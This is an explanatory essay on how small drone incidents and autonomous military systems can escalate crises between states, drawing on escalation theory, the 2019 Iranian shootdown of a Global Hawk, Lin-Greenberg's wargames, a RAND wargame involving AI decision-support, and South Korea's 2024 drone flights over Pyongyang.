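# Small Provocations, Autonomous Systems and the Risk of Escalation Between Rival States

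## How a small incident can become a large crisis

Drones are uncrewed aircraft or vessels that are steered remotely or follow a programmed route. Hostile states use them to watch, test and attack one another. A drone worth a few thousand dollars can do little physical damage, but one that strays over the wrong border can destabilize a government. Latvia's government fell in 2026 in a dispute over diverted Ukrainian drones. Other drone incidents have led to air strikes, though most have led to a protest note or no response.

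In the early Cold War, scholars began to study how conflicts grow, because they feared that a clash between the United States and the Soviet Union would end in nuclear war. Their terms also apply, with some adjustment, to an incident involving a stray drone.

### Terms

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or geographic scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. This definition follows *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study that the RAND Corporation wrote for the US Air Force in 2008. Whether a change counts as escalation depends mainly on how the two sides see it, so a single shell on a town that both armies had spared may be escalation, while more shelling along a front they already shell is not. Strategists call the use of a new weapon or an attack on a new kind of target vertical escalation, and a spread to new territory horizontal escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds*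 also uses the term political escalation for wider war aims and looser restraints. In the sections below, the term instead means large political effects, such as a fallen government, broken relations or emergency powers, without any new use of force.

An incident usually begins with a provocation, which is any act, deliberate or not, that the other side sees as a challenge calling for a response. The other side must then work out what the object involved is and who sent it. Misidentification is a mistake about the object, as when a radar crew takes an airliner for a missile. Attribution means deciding who was responsible, and misattribution means getting that wrong. A crew can identify a drone's model correctly and still blame the wrong country, because several armies may fly the same model.

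The time the two governments have to resolve the incident depends partly on crisis stability, meaning how little pressure either side feels to strike first or strike harder. In a stable crisis, as Michael Horowitz describes it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, neither side feels pressure to pre-empt if both want to avoid war, and war would begin only if one of them chose it. Weapons that are powerful but easy to destroy undermine this stability because their owner must use them early or risk losing them.

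A drone can be remotely flown, automated or autonomous, and a single aircraft can work in all three ways during one flight. A soldier steers a remotely flown quadcopter by video link. An automated drone follows fixed rules once someone has started it, for example by flying from one stored coordinate to the next. An autonomous drone also chooses among actions without a human decision each time, for instance by picking its own target from a camera image. The type of control matters when judging whether a border crossing was intentional. The pilot of a remotely flown drone either flew it across or lost control of it. An automated drone may cross because of spoofing, the sending of false satellite-navigation signals that make it miscalculate its position, and the people who launched it may learn of the crossing from the news.

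Drones and autonomous command systems create different dangers. *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems*, a paper in the Australian defence journal The Forge, links drones to moral hazard, because a commander who risks no crew may use force more readily. It links autonomous command systems to the dangers of speed. Either kind of system can make errors that a rival mistakes for deliberate acts.

### Four routes

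*Dangerous Thresholds* describes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. The fourth route, catalytic escalation, comes from Cold War nuclear strategy.

| Route | How the incident grows | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A state crosses a limit, knowing that its rival will probably see escalation | State A sends armed drones over State B's capital to force it back to talks |
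| Inadvertent | A state acts on purpose but does not expect its rival to see the act as so serious | State A maps a strait by drone, and State B takes the flights for the start of a blockade |
| Accidental | A malfunction or an unauthorised act occurs, which no leader ordered | State A's patrol drone loses its signal and crashes into State B's barracks |
| Catalytic | A third party sets two states against each other | A militia paints State A's markings on a drone and flies it into State B's embassy |

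Deterrence can prevent deliberate escalation, because someone is weighing the consequences, but it cannot prevent escalation that nobody recognises as a choice. In 1995, during NATO's bombing of the Bosnian Serb army, planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence site because the missiles suited the job. No one had fired them in that war before, and Serbian leaders took them for a major escalation. A misunderstanding in Korea had far worse consequences. In 1950 Chinese leaders tried to convey that they would enter the war if United Nations forces kept advancing north. They put it too subtly, American officials dismissed the possibility, and the Chinese leaders did not realise that their message had failed. Two more years of fighting followed. *Dangerous Thresholds* proposes that governments explain their own limits and study the other side's. This is difficult, because a government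 that explains its limits may also reveal its weak points.

Accidents call for different measures, such as better training, clearer orders and more reliable machines. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers attacked London by mistake. British bombers raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the bombing campaign against British cities. Britain's reply to the accident was deliberate, and many crises combine different routes to escalation in this way. The remedies can also work against each other. Keeping forces on high alert may deter an attack but lead to more accidents. A visible reluctance to fight may calm a nervous rival but tempt a bold one into small attacks, a problem strategists call the stability-instability paradox.

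No third party has ever set off a nuclear war, but during the Cold War people feared that a small nuclear power would start an exchange between the superpowers and, like a catalyst in chemistry, come out of it unchanged. In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) argues that digital deception has made this much-doubted idea more plausible. Most of his evidence is invented scenarios, such as a group that fakes a cyberattack on each of two rivals so that each blames the other. His one real example appears in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In 2016 a news site falsely reported an Israeli nuclear threat against Pakistan, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry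 then said the story was fictitious. The episode shows that a false report can provoke a minister into making a nuclear threat, though such a threat is still far from a launch.

### Why the response outgrows the incident

The best-known picture of escalation is a ladder. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, gave it 44 rungs in *On Escalation* (1965), and more than half of them involved some use of nuclear weapons. The picture is useful but misleading. *Dangerous Thresholds* points out that nobody climbs a ladder by accident, whereas conflicts often grow without anyone meaning them to. A better comparison is a climber on a treacherous slope, with the worst outcome at the bottom. The rungs also have no agreed order. Two countries may disagree, for example, about whether an attempt to kill a president is a worse provocation than an insult to the national religion.

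The most important points in an escalation are thresholds, the limits whose crossing at least one side treats as a change in the conflict. Thomas Schelling, an economist whose books of the 1960s shaped the field, argued that enemies who cannot negotiate still keep to some limits because those limits stand out. Two armies can observe "no gas" without discussing it, but they could not observe "some gas" because nobody would know how much was allowed. Richard Smoke based his account of escalation in *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977) on the crossing of such conspicuous limits. A border is one, which helps to explain why a drone a few kilometres inside it can matter more than its warhead would suggest. The NATO treaty puts two others in writing, with Article 4 providing for consultation when a member feels threatened and Article 5 for collective defence after an armed attack. The treaty does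 not settle whether a stray drone is an armed attack, and leaders often do not know their own thresholds on such matters until someone crosses them.

Once that happens, leaders worry about how they look. A rival who faces no consequences for one violation may try another. Voters may punish a leader who makes a threat and then backs down, a penalty that the political scientist James Fearon named "audience costs" in 1994. Emotion adds to both worries. In the roundtable *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott cite experiments in which anger made people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear made them more cautious. They consider the desire for revenge after an attack one of the most destabilising pressures on a leader in a crisis.

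Short decision times make all this worse. People in a hurry fall back on intuition, and they may also accept a machine's advice when their own judgement should have overruled it, a tendency called automation bias. Horowitz takes the danger seriously but suggests that others exaggerate it, since armed forces test their systems rigorously and leaders dislike anything that limits their options in a crisis.

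Drones also increase uncertainty about intent. *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, a brief by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes how current and former officials and operators responded to four hypothetical scenarios. Most began by insisting that they would treat a drone like a crewed aircraft, but their answers diverged under further questioning. Some saw the drone as a "new rung" on the escalation ladder, a way to act without showing full commitment, but a rival may not see it that way. Most thought a naval commander would be quicker to fire on an approaching drone than on a crewed plane, partly because a remote pilot may not see a warning pass. Losing a drone also tends to anger its owner less than losing a crew, so both sides may take risks with drones that they would not take with people.

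The same brief describes an incident that escalated on 10 February 2018, when Israeli forces shot down an Iranian drone that had entered Israeli airspace from a base in Syria. Israel said the drone was armed. Israeli jets bombed the base, Syrian crews fired missiles at the eight returning aircraft, and one F-16 crashed in northern Israel after its two pilots ejected. Israel then struck twelve Iranian and Syrian targets, and Russia complained that the attack had hampered Russian operations. By CSIS's reading, Israeli leaders thought that losing one drone would not deter Iran from sending another. By contrast, Washington barely reacted when Iran claimed to have forced down an American stealth drone inside Iranian airspace, perhaps because the mission was secret or the loss was minor.

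### Can a war start by accident?

In the exchange of February 2018, people chose every step that followed the drone's flight. Scholars disagree about whether wars ever begin without such choices.

Thomas Schelling's theory of nuclear threats depends on small incidents being able to grow into war. Nuclear war would destroy both sides, so no sane leader can credibly threaten to start one, but a leader can credibly raise the risk of one. Schelling imagined two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither will push the other off, since both would fall, but either can dance on the loose gravel until the other gives way. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and the practice is generally known as brinkmanship. It works only if an accident, a false alarm or a disobedient officer really could bring on a war that neither leader wants. That possibility also alarmed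 Schelling, and in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) he called for forces that need not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash.

The standard example of inadvertent war was 1914, when military timetables supposedly dragged statesmen into a conflict they no longer controlled. In a 1990 article, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found very little evidence for this claim. Jacques Hymans, in his introduction to the brinkmanship roundtable, summarises the finding that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not lose control of events but gave up the search for peace and let them run. Trachtenberg also objected that the theory of inadvertent war rests to an extraordinary degree on this single episode. Jack Levy and Thomas Christensen debated his reading with him in print in 1991. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, German mobilisation required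 an invasion of Belgium, which activated Britain's promise to defend that country, and nobody outside the German army could have told the chancellor so. This complicates Trachtenberg's reading, because even if Bethmann Hollweg chose to let events run, he did so without knowing part of what that choice involved.

Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, extends the criticism to the theories of deterrence, bargaining and conflict spirals that build on accidental war, of which he finds no good historical example. Counts of wars give him some support. Poor crisis stability should produce pre-emptive wars, which states start because they expect an attack very soon. The political scientist Dan Reiter found only three in a century, according to an essay from the Carnegie Council: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. Dan Lindley's higher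 figure in *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006), about 29 per cent of the 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon, does not contradict Reiter's count, because it includes preventive wars, which states start against a more distant danger and which are much more common. However, two of Reiter's three wars are also the usual examples of inadvertent escalation.

Erik Lin-Greenberg offers a recent version of the sceptical case in *Wars Are Not Accidents* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024). He argues that leaders in dangerous crises usually look for a way out, as American leaders did in 1962 when they held fire after Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane over Cuba. Such restraint depends on having a way to communicate with the other side and an outcome that both governments can present at home as a success.

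Pauly and McDermott agree that someone always chooses whether to escalate, but they do not find this reassuring. In their version of Schelling's cliff, a climber who slips lands on a ledge, hurt but still able to choose between climbing back and jumping, and an enraged leader may jump. In reply, Joshua Rovner suspects that brinkmanship matters less than either camp supposes, and that such threats neither win concessions nor cause escalation.

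This disagreement matters for policy, especially on Taiwan. According to StratNews Global, Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University considers a "war of chance" the most likely danger there and harder to prevent than a planned invasion. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), by contrast, argue that a military mishap can be a pretext for war but not its cause. Policymakers who agree with them will spend more on deterrence and be less confident that hotlines can prevent a war.

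The evidence supports the sceptics' view that leaders decide on wars, but the sceptics have shown much less about how incidents affect those leaders. In August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours defending themselves against a North Vietnamese attack that never took place. The United States bombed North Vietnamese naval bases in response, and within days Congress authorised President Lyndon Johnson to use force. The supposed attack does not explain the Vietnam War, but it helped to bring about the raids and the vote. The sceptics' argument also covers only wars, whereas a stray drone can cause a coalition to collapse even if nobody in the region has considered fighting.

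### The incidents that came to nothing

People remember the mistaken raid on London because the Blitz followed. Stray bombs that lead to nothing are usually forgotten, so a list of famous incidents contains mostly the ones that grew. The Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* warns that analysts who study only the times when states fight, and ignore the times when they settle, misjudge their rivals. If a hundred drones cross a border and two of the crossings end in air strikes, a historian who starts from the strikes will find a drone behind each, and perhaps a confused radar report and an angry speech. But only two in a hundred crossings led to strikes, and many of the others may also have involved confused reports and angry speeches.

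CSIS notes that forces in and around Syria fired on drones many times after the civil war began there, without obvious escalation until the clash of February 2018. The National Interest's *How America and China Could Stumble to War* compares such events to sparks in a forest, where most start no fire and the dryness of the ground often decides which do. Even with a full list of incidents, it is hard to predict which will escalate. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that if leaders in a crisis cannot tell whether it will end in war, the same uncertainty must be present in crises that end in peace. Finding uncertainty before a war therefore does not explain why that crisis ended differently, unless the researcher knows more than the leaders did.

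It can also be unclear when an incident is over. Lin-Greenberg cites Iran's drone and missile barrage against Israel in April 2024 as a case where red lines were crossed without leading to full-scale war. Fourteen months later, Israel attacked Iran and the two countries fought for twelve days. Whether the barrage counts as an incident that did not escalate depends on the length of time considered.

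In each of the cases in the following sections, a drone or an automated system caused or worsened a confrontation, or raised the suspicion of one, between states or within a state that felt under threat. Some cases led to strikes, one to the fall of a government and several to very little. All of them were reported in newspapers, so incidents that two governments agreed to keep quiet are missing. The cases are therefore better evidence of how an incident grows or dies down than of how often either happens.

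## Iran's shooting down of an American drone in 2019, and the wargames on lost drones

Early on 20 June 2019, Gulf time, an Iranian surface-to-air missile destroyed an American surveillance drone over the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. The drone was a Global Hawk, a large, remotely piloted jet that can fly for many hours, and it cost about $130 million. According to U.S. Air Forces Central Command (2019), Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired the missile from near Goruk, in Iran, while the drone was flying near the site of their recent attacks at sea.

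The two governments disagreed about where the drone was when Iran shot it down. U.S. Central Command (2019) placed it in international airspace and called the attack unprovoked. Iran's Revolutionary Guards placed it over Iran, and a foreign ministry spokesman in Tehran spoke of "illegal trespassing", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Pentagon showed reporters a map of the location, and President Donald Trump said the Americans had it "documented scientifically, not just words", according to the White House transcript, but Iran kept to its account. The location mattered because military aircraft may fly freely in international airspace, while a state may defend its own airspace against intruders.

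Trump publicly hinted at a strike that day but also offered Iran an excuse. When reporters asked about a strike, he told them they would soon find out (MPR News, *Trump says he called off strike on Iran*, 2019). Riechmann (2019), in *Trump Suggests Iran's Shooting Down of Drone Was an Accident*, reported that he called the shootdown a very big mistake and suggested that nobody had planned it. He guessed that a general, or someone "loose and stupid", had fired without good reason. The Guards, however, said they had fired at a trespassing drone. Such a mistake was possible, since an Iranian crew shot down an airliner by mistake the following January. Trump's guess was also convenient, because an unauthorised shot by one officer calls for a smaller response than an attack by a government. Good Morning America also quoted him as saying that "we had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have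 made "a big, big difference".

According to The Forge, Trump still ordered a strike on Iran but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. He said he did not think it was "proportionate". The United States attacked Iranian computer systems instead. The Forge names radar installations and missile batteries as the targets, while a *New York Times* report that August described damage to Iran's ability to target oil tankers, so there may have been more than one operation.

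Scholars have drawn opposite lessons from the shootdown. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) treats it as a case of restraint, because Washington publicly admitted the loss but did not bomb Iran. The Forge treats it as escalation caused by moral hazard, citing the view of the Soufan Center, a security research group, that Iranian leaders expected the destruction of an uncrewed aircraft to change little. The Forge calls that a misjudgement, since Trump ordered a strike and then expanded the conflict into cyberspace. But if Iran's leaders did expect this, they were largely correct, because Washington did not bomb them. It came within an hour of doing so, however, and Trump could have decided otherwise on the same facts.

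### When the aircraft had a crew

Two incidents near the Syrian border in 2015 come close to a controlled comparison. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Moscow denied losing any aircraft and did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russian forces then bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, hit a Turkish supply convoy from the air and sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean. Russia also announced sanctions and moved to stop its citizens taking holidays in Turkey, and its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, cancelled a trip to Ankara. Lin-Greenberg (2019) describes these reactions more fully in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, the dissertation behind his later article.

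The two incidents differed in more than whether a crew was aboard. The jet was Russia's second loss to Turkey in two months, and a government may be less willing to overlook a second shootdown than a first. Denial was also easier in October, when American officials merely suspected that the drone was Russian. During the Cold War, the United States generally refused to acknowledge drones lost over communist states, even after its rivals had paraded the wreckage through their capitals. A government can seldom do this with a dead or captured pilot. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and the dispute led to the cancellation of a summit. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, because both governments would have kept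 quiet. Nobody can check that, but it fits what Washington did when it lost drones.

Pakistan and Iran behaved similarly in 2017. That June, Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone over its own territory, and the Iranian government made no public comment. Only a month earlier, Iranian officials had publicly threatened strikes on Pakistani soil after militants based in Pakistan attacked Iranian security forces.

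But the loss of a crew does not always lead to a strike. In 1969 North Korea shot down a US Navy reconnaissance plane and killed the 31 Americans aboard. The United States mobilised a large force, but President Richard Nixon did not order an attack. President John Kennedy also chose not to retaliate when a spy plane was shot down over Cuba in 1962, though he told his advisers that the United States should bomb the missile sites if its planes were fired on again. The crisis ended without a second loss. In February 2019 Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. India reportedly threatened missile strikes, and Pakistan released him before any took place. The captured pilot gave India a reason to escalate, but he also gave Pakistan a concession to offer, and a wrecked drone is much less likely to do either.

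### Seven teams, two aircraft

Real incidents differ in many ways at once, so Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and an officer in the US Air Force Reserve, designed a fictional incident in which only the aircraft would vary. *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) describes the wargames he ran at Harvard and MIT Lincoln Laboratory in the autumn of 2017 for 28 people with military experience. He randomly divided them into seven teams of three to five. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to prepare a response for a senior commander. Half the players had worked in air defence or with drones and could answer their teammates' technical questions.

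The scenario involved two fictional states in Central Asia. Dakastan, an American ally that hosts a US air base, is quarrelling with its autocratic neighbour Katunia over a resource-rich border region. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and most of the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a crewed plane that does much the same job, and that its four crew members had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

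None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed a strike. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn Katunia. Another wanted a condemnation at the United Nations, a threat of sanctions and fighter escorts for future drones. A third combined a formal protest with a higher alert level and another reconnaissance flight. An officer on one of these three teams said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The fourth team sent aircraft on a show of force near the disputed region. According to the dissertation, its members had first agreed to destroy the missile site, but settled for the show of force because they feared where a strike might lead.

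All three teams that lost a crew proposed strikes. One chose a single missile site and planned to hit it from Dakastani airspace, to avoid putting more Americans at risk. Another chose military hangars, partly because few people were likely to die there. The third would attack any Katunian forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. Two of the teams sent troops into Katunia to recover the dead, and the other asked for their return through diplomats. Only one of the teams that lost a drone considered sending anyone to recover the wreckage, and only if it was easy.

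Lin-Greenberg expected the difference to come from anger and from a calculated wish to prevent further attacks. He found both in the note-takers' transcripts of the discussions. Players on the drone teams joked about the loss, and one asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" After the loss of a crew, an army colonel said that the gloves were off. But both groups talked mostly about consequences. All four drone teams worried that retaliation would set off unwanted escalation. Three of them also worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation, though Lin-Greenberg had predicted little talk of reputation after the loss of a drone. The players thought the loss mattered, and they looked for the mildest response that Katunia would still notice.

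Players who lost a crew were cautious too. On the team that chose to strike a single missile site, a cyber operations officer argued for moving forces into position first and bombing only if Katunia continued. An army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of missile launchers or the command system behind them. The team settled on a plan between the two.

### What individual officers chose

In the wargames, the loss of the crewed aircraft always killed four people, so the games cannot show whether the players were reacting to the deaths or to the attack on a crewed plane. For his dissertation, Lin-Greenberg gave 78 American officers a survey that separates the two. They read that a militarily strong regional power had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace, much as in the American account of June 2019. The aircraft was either a Global Hawk drone or a U-2,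 and the U-2's pilot had died, been captured or been rescued by American forces. The officers chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site.

| Aircraft and pilot | Officers asked | Limited airstrike | Show of force | Sanctions, protest or no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, pilot killed | 21 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| U-2, pilot captured | 19 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| U-2, pilot rescued | 19 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
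| Global Hawk drone | 19 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

About 81 per cent of the officers who read that a pilot had died wanted a military response, meaning a strike or a show of force, compared with 37 per cent of those who read that a drone had been lost. The figure was 68 per cent when the pilot was captured and 53 per cent when the pilot was rescued. Officers seem to regard an attack on a crewed plane as more serious than an attack on a drone even when nobody dies, perhaps because the attacker was willing to kill. The groups are small, however, and the gap between capture and rescue is only three officers. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg reports a similar survey of 158 officers, who on average also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone.

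He put the same question to 1,609 members of the American public and varied the strength of the rival. When a pilot died, 30 per cent wanted an airstrike on a weak rival and about 24 per cent on a strong one. When a drone was lost, the figures were 10 and 6 per cent. More than a third of those who read about a drone gave the low stakes as their reason, but almost nobody who read about a dead pilot did.

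In another survey, Lin-Greenberg reversed the roles and asked 78 officers what they would do about an armed aircraft that repeatedly approached a coalition base in the Middle East and ignored radio calls. Half read that it was a Russian-made Su-25 attack jet, and half that it was an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone. About 51 per cent were prepared to shoot down the drone, compared with 10 per cent for the jet. Four in five preferred to have fighters intercept the jet. Officers were also more likely to see hostile intent in the drone, although the two aircraft behaved identically. One suggested that the jet's pilot might be having radio trouble. Another reasoned that shooting down a drone sends a message without killing anyone on the other side.

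### More incidents, fewer strikes

Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, extends the argument to American and Israeli drone operations and makes three claims. First, drones gather intelligence that can help leaders avoid a dangerous confrontation. Second, a drone attack provokes the target state less than an attack by a crewed aircraft because it offends the state's honour less. Third, leaders who lose a drone are less likely to escalate than leaders who lose a crew. The wargames described above test only the third claim. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that drones make conflict more frequent, because leaders use them where they would not risk a pilot. He calls this a moral hazard, as does The Forge, and describes the trends as "probabilistic rather than deterministic".

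The February 2018 exchange between Israel and Iran counts against the second claim, because a single drone led Israel to bomb the base it was operated from. However, the incident drew in pilots, and Israel launched its larger wave of strikes only after losing a crewed F-16.

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven teams are too few for statistical inference, but the clean split is still unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to strike anyway, a random draw would have put exactly those three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. The size of the effect is much less certain. In the survey, 4 of the 19 officers who lost a drone (about 21 per cent) wanted an airstrike. If each drone team had had the same chance of choosing one, all four would still have held back about 39 per cent of the time. The wargames show that a strike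 is less likely after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, but not that it is rare.

No one played Katunia, either. The teams responded to a script, and the game ended before anyone could see whether Katunia would react to their plans by backing down or firing again. One of the mild plans would have sent fighters to escort the next drone past the missile batteries, putting their crews in danger. A second Katunian missile could then have killed a pilot, and the responses of the three teams that lost a crew show what might have followed.

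Presidents have been both more and less restrained than the players in the wargames. Every team that lost a crew proposed a strike, but Nixon and Kennedy did not strike after losing theirs. Lin-Greenberg notes that players may take more risks in a game because nothing real is at stake. All four teams that lost a drone rejected a strike, whereas Trump at first ordered one. The players were military planners, while Trump also had to think about voters. The players were also all American, and the United States has more drones to lose than most countries.

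Lin-Greenberg also expects states to lose patience with repeated drone losses if the attacks begin to interfere with military operations, and to lose it sooner if their fleets are small. One of the drone teams in his wargames threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. If a government made that threat in public, audience costs would make the next loss harder to overlook.

Restraint over lost drones may also invite more attacks on them. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg showed that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. According to The Forge, this calculation was at work in the Black Sea in 2023, when a Russian fighter tried to dump fuel on the sensors of an American Reaper drone and collided with it. States are also quicker to launch drones than crewed aircraft. In a wargame about whether to send a reconnaissance flight to the Dakastani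 border, only one team chose a crewed aircraft, and it sent a drone as well. One player thought a lost drone would be something to "let slide", but another thought Katunia would be more likely to shoot at a drone.

More incidents can cancel out the benefit of milder responses. Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals have 10 incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, each with a 10 per cent chance of leading to a strike. The expected number of strikes is 10 × 0.10, or 1.0 a year. Now suppose that drones replace the crewed aircraft and incidents rise to 60 a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to a strike. The expected number rises to 60 × 0.02, or 1.2, because there are six times as many incidents and the risk from each is only five times lower. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one strike during the year also rises, from about 65 to about 70 per cent.

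The break-even point is the ratio between the two chances, here 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Drones therefore reduce the number of strikes only if they cause fewer than five times as many incidents as crewed aircraft, or fewer than 50 a year. If the drones fly in addition to the crewed aircraft, they cannot reduce the total, and the rivals can expect 2.2 strikes a year.

The real ratio is unknown, and Lin-Greenberg's evidence gives very different values. In the wargames no drone team chose a strike, which would make the ratio infinite. In the survey of officers, 57 per cent wanted an airstrike after a pilot's death and 21 per cent after the loss of a drone, a ratio of 2.7. At that ratio, drones would lead to more strikes if they multiplied the number of shootdowns by more than 2.7. The public's answers give a ratio between 3 and 4. All these figures describe what people say they would do after a shootdown.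 They do not measure how much more often shootdowns happen when states have drones, which matters just as much.

Counting strikes also leaves out their size. Lin-Greenberg argues partly that drone incidents stay small, and two limited raids on empty launchers may be less dangerous than one attack that kills a hundred soldiers. But the usual small size of drone incidents is little reassurance if the rare exception is large.

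### A wargame with autonomous systems

The Predator in Lin-Greenberg's games had a remote pilot, and people made every decision about it. In a wargame by the RAND Corporation, machines made some of the decisions. RAND published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all use large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, has described the game move by move.

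China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set the missile defences on their ships to work without human approval. China only watched the exercises, then, on the advice of its AI, sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans did not understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed.

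China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had yet died when the allies decided that they had put up with enough and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets around the islands, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

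The deaths of the submarine's crew led to the largest attack of the game, as one would expect from Lin-Greenberg's work. But the loss of uncrewed aircraft did not produce the restraint he found. The aircraft were lost after a blockade and the sinking of a ship, and the allies were responding to the whole series. Lin-Greenberg could not test the effect of repeated losses because his games had a single round. The Sasakawa account also attributes the escalation to the ease with which players attacked machines. China may have thought it safe to sink an empty ship and shoot down empty aircraft, but those attacks exhausted its opponents' patience.

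RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa account shows misunderstandings more clearly than any effect of speed. The Americans could not interpret a blockade that a machine had recommended, and the allies' switch to fully automatic defences, which they meant as a signal, drew no visible reaction. The players had several moves in which to reconsider, and people made the decision to sink the submarine. RAND's researchers also suspect that machines will be worse than people at recognising an opponent's attempts to de-escalate, and later simulations have tested this in language models. They add that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding, since a rival who expects little anger over a lost machine has less reason to hold back from attacking it.

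According to the Sasakawa account, the safest arrangement in RAND's analysis is one in which people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people have time to think and losing a machine kills no one. Japan and the United States came close to this in the game. China did the opposite, leaving more decisions to AI while keeping sailors in the line of fire. But the safer arrangement left the allies reacting to China's moves, which a commander who wants to win may not accept. This was a single game, and other players might have stopped after the failed blockade. When it ended, the American side said its next step would have been to consider attacking China's aircraft carriers.

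## South Korean drones over Pyongyang, 2024

The players who lost a Predator in Lin-Greenberg's wargames looked for a reply that would not start a war, but South Korean judges have found that then-President Yoon Suk Yeol wanted to provoke an armed response from North Korea. They concluded that he approved drone flights over Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, in October 2024 so that he could use the response to justify martial law, the emergency rule of a country by its armed forces. North Korea did not attack, but Yoon declared martial law that December anyway and lost his office over it. In June 2026 a court sentenced him to 30 years in prison for the drone flights, and on 4 December an appeals court cut the term to 23 years.

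### The flights and the wreck

North Korea had sent thousands of balloons carrying rubbish into the South earlier in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026). On 11 October its foreign ministry accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang at night and dropping propaganda leaflets on the ruling party's headquarters. An hour later the North began launching balloons again, as Jung reported in *South Korean ex-president Yoon's trial begins over Pyongyang drone allegations* (2025). On 14 October Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, blamed the South Korean military.

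North Korea said a security sweep in Pyongyang had found a crashed drone the day before. State media published photographs on 19 October of an aircraft with wide, V-shaped wings. North Korea identified it as a type that the South had shown at a military parade earlier that month (ABC News, *North Korea claims it discovered the remains of a South Korean drone*), and outside analysts agreed that it resembled a South Korean military drone. Pyongyang repeated a warning that it would treat another flight as "a declaration of war" (DW, *North Korea claims to have found crashed South Korean drone*, 2024).

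On 28 October the North published what it described as the drone's flight log. According to the log, the drone left Baengnyeong, a South Korean island closer to Pyongyang than to Seoul, at 23:25 on 8 October, then released leaflets near the foreign ministry at 01:32 and over the defence ministry three minutes later. TASS, the Russian state news agency, relayed the North's explanation that the control module signalled a release device when the drone reached a point on its programmed route. If so, the drone was automated and nobody had to steer it over the city.

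All of this came from North Korean state media, and experts objected that the flight history did not match data the North had already released, according to Daum's *North claims analysis of drone proves departure from South's Baengnyeong Island*. But South Korea's Defense Intelligence Agency later confirmed the central accusation, telling lawmakers in a closed briefing in November 2025 that the South's military drones had entered the North's airspace in early October 2024.

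The number of flights is less certain. Jung gives the investigators' dates as 3, 6 and 9 October. KION reported that Kim Byung-joo, a lawmaker and retired general, relied on whistleblowers in the Drone Operations Command and listed 3 October, the night of 8 to 9 October and 13 November. Prosecutors counted more than ten drones in October and November, according to JURIST's *South Korea prosecutors seek 30-year sentence for ex-president*.

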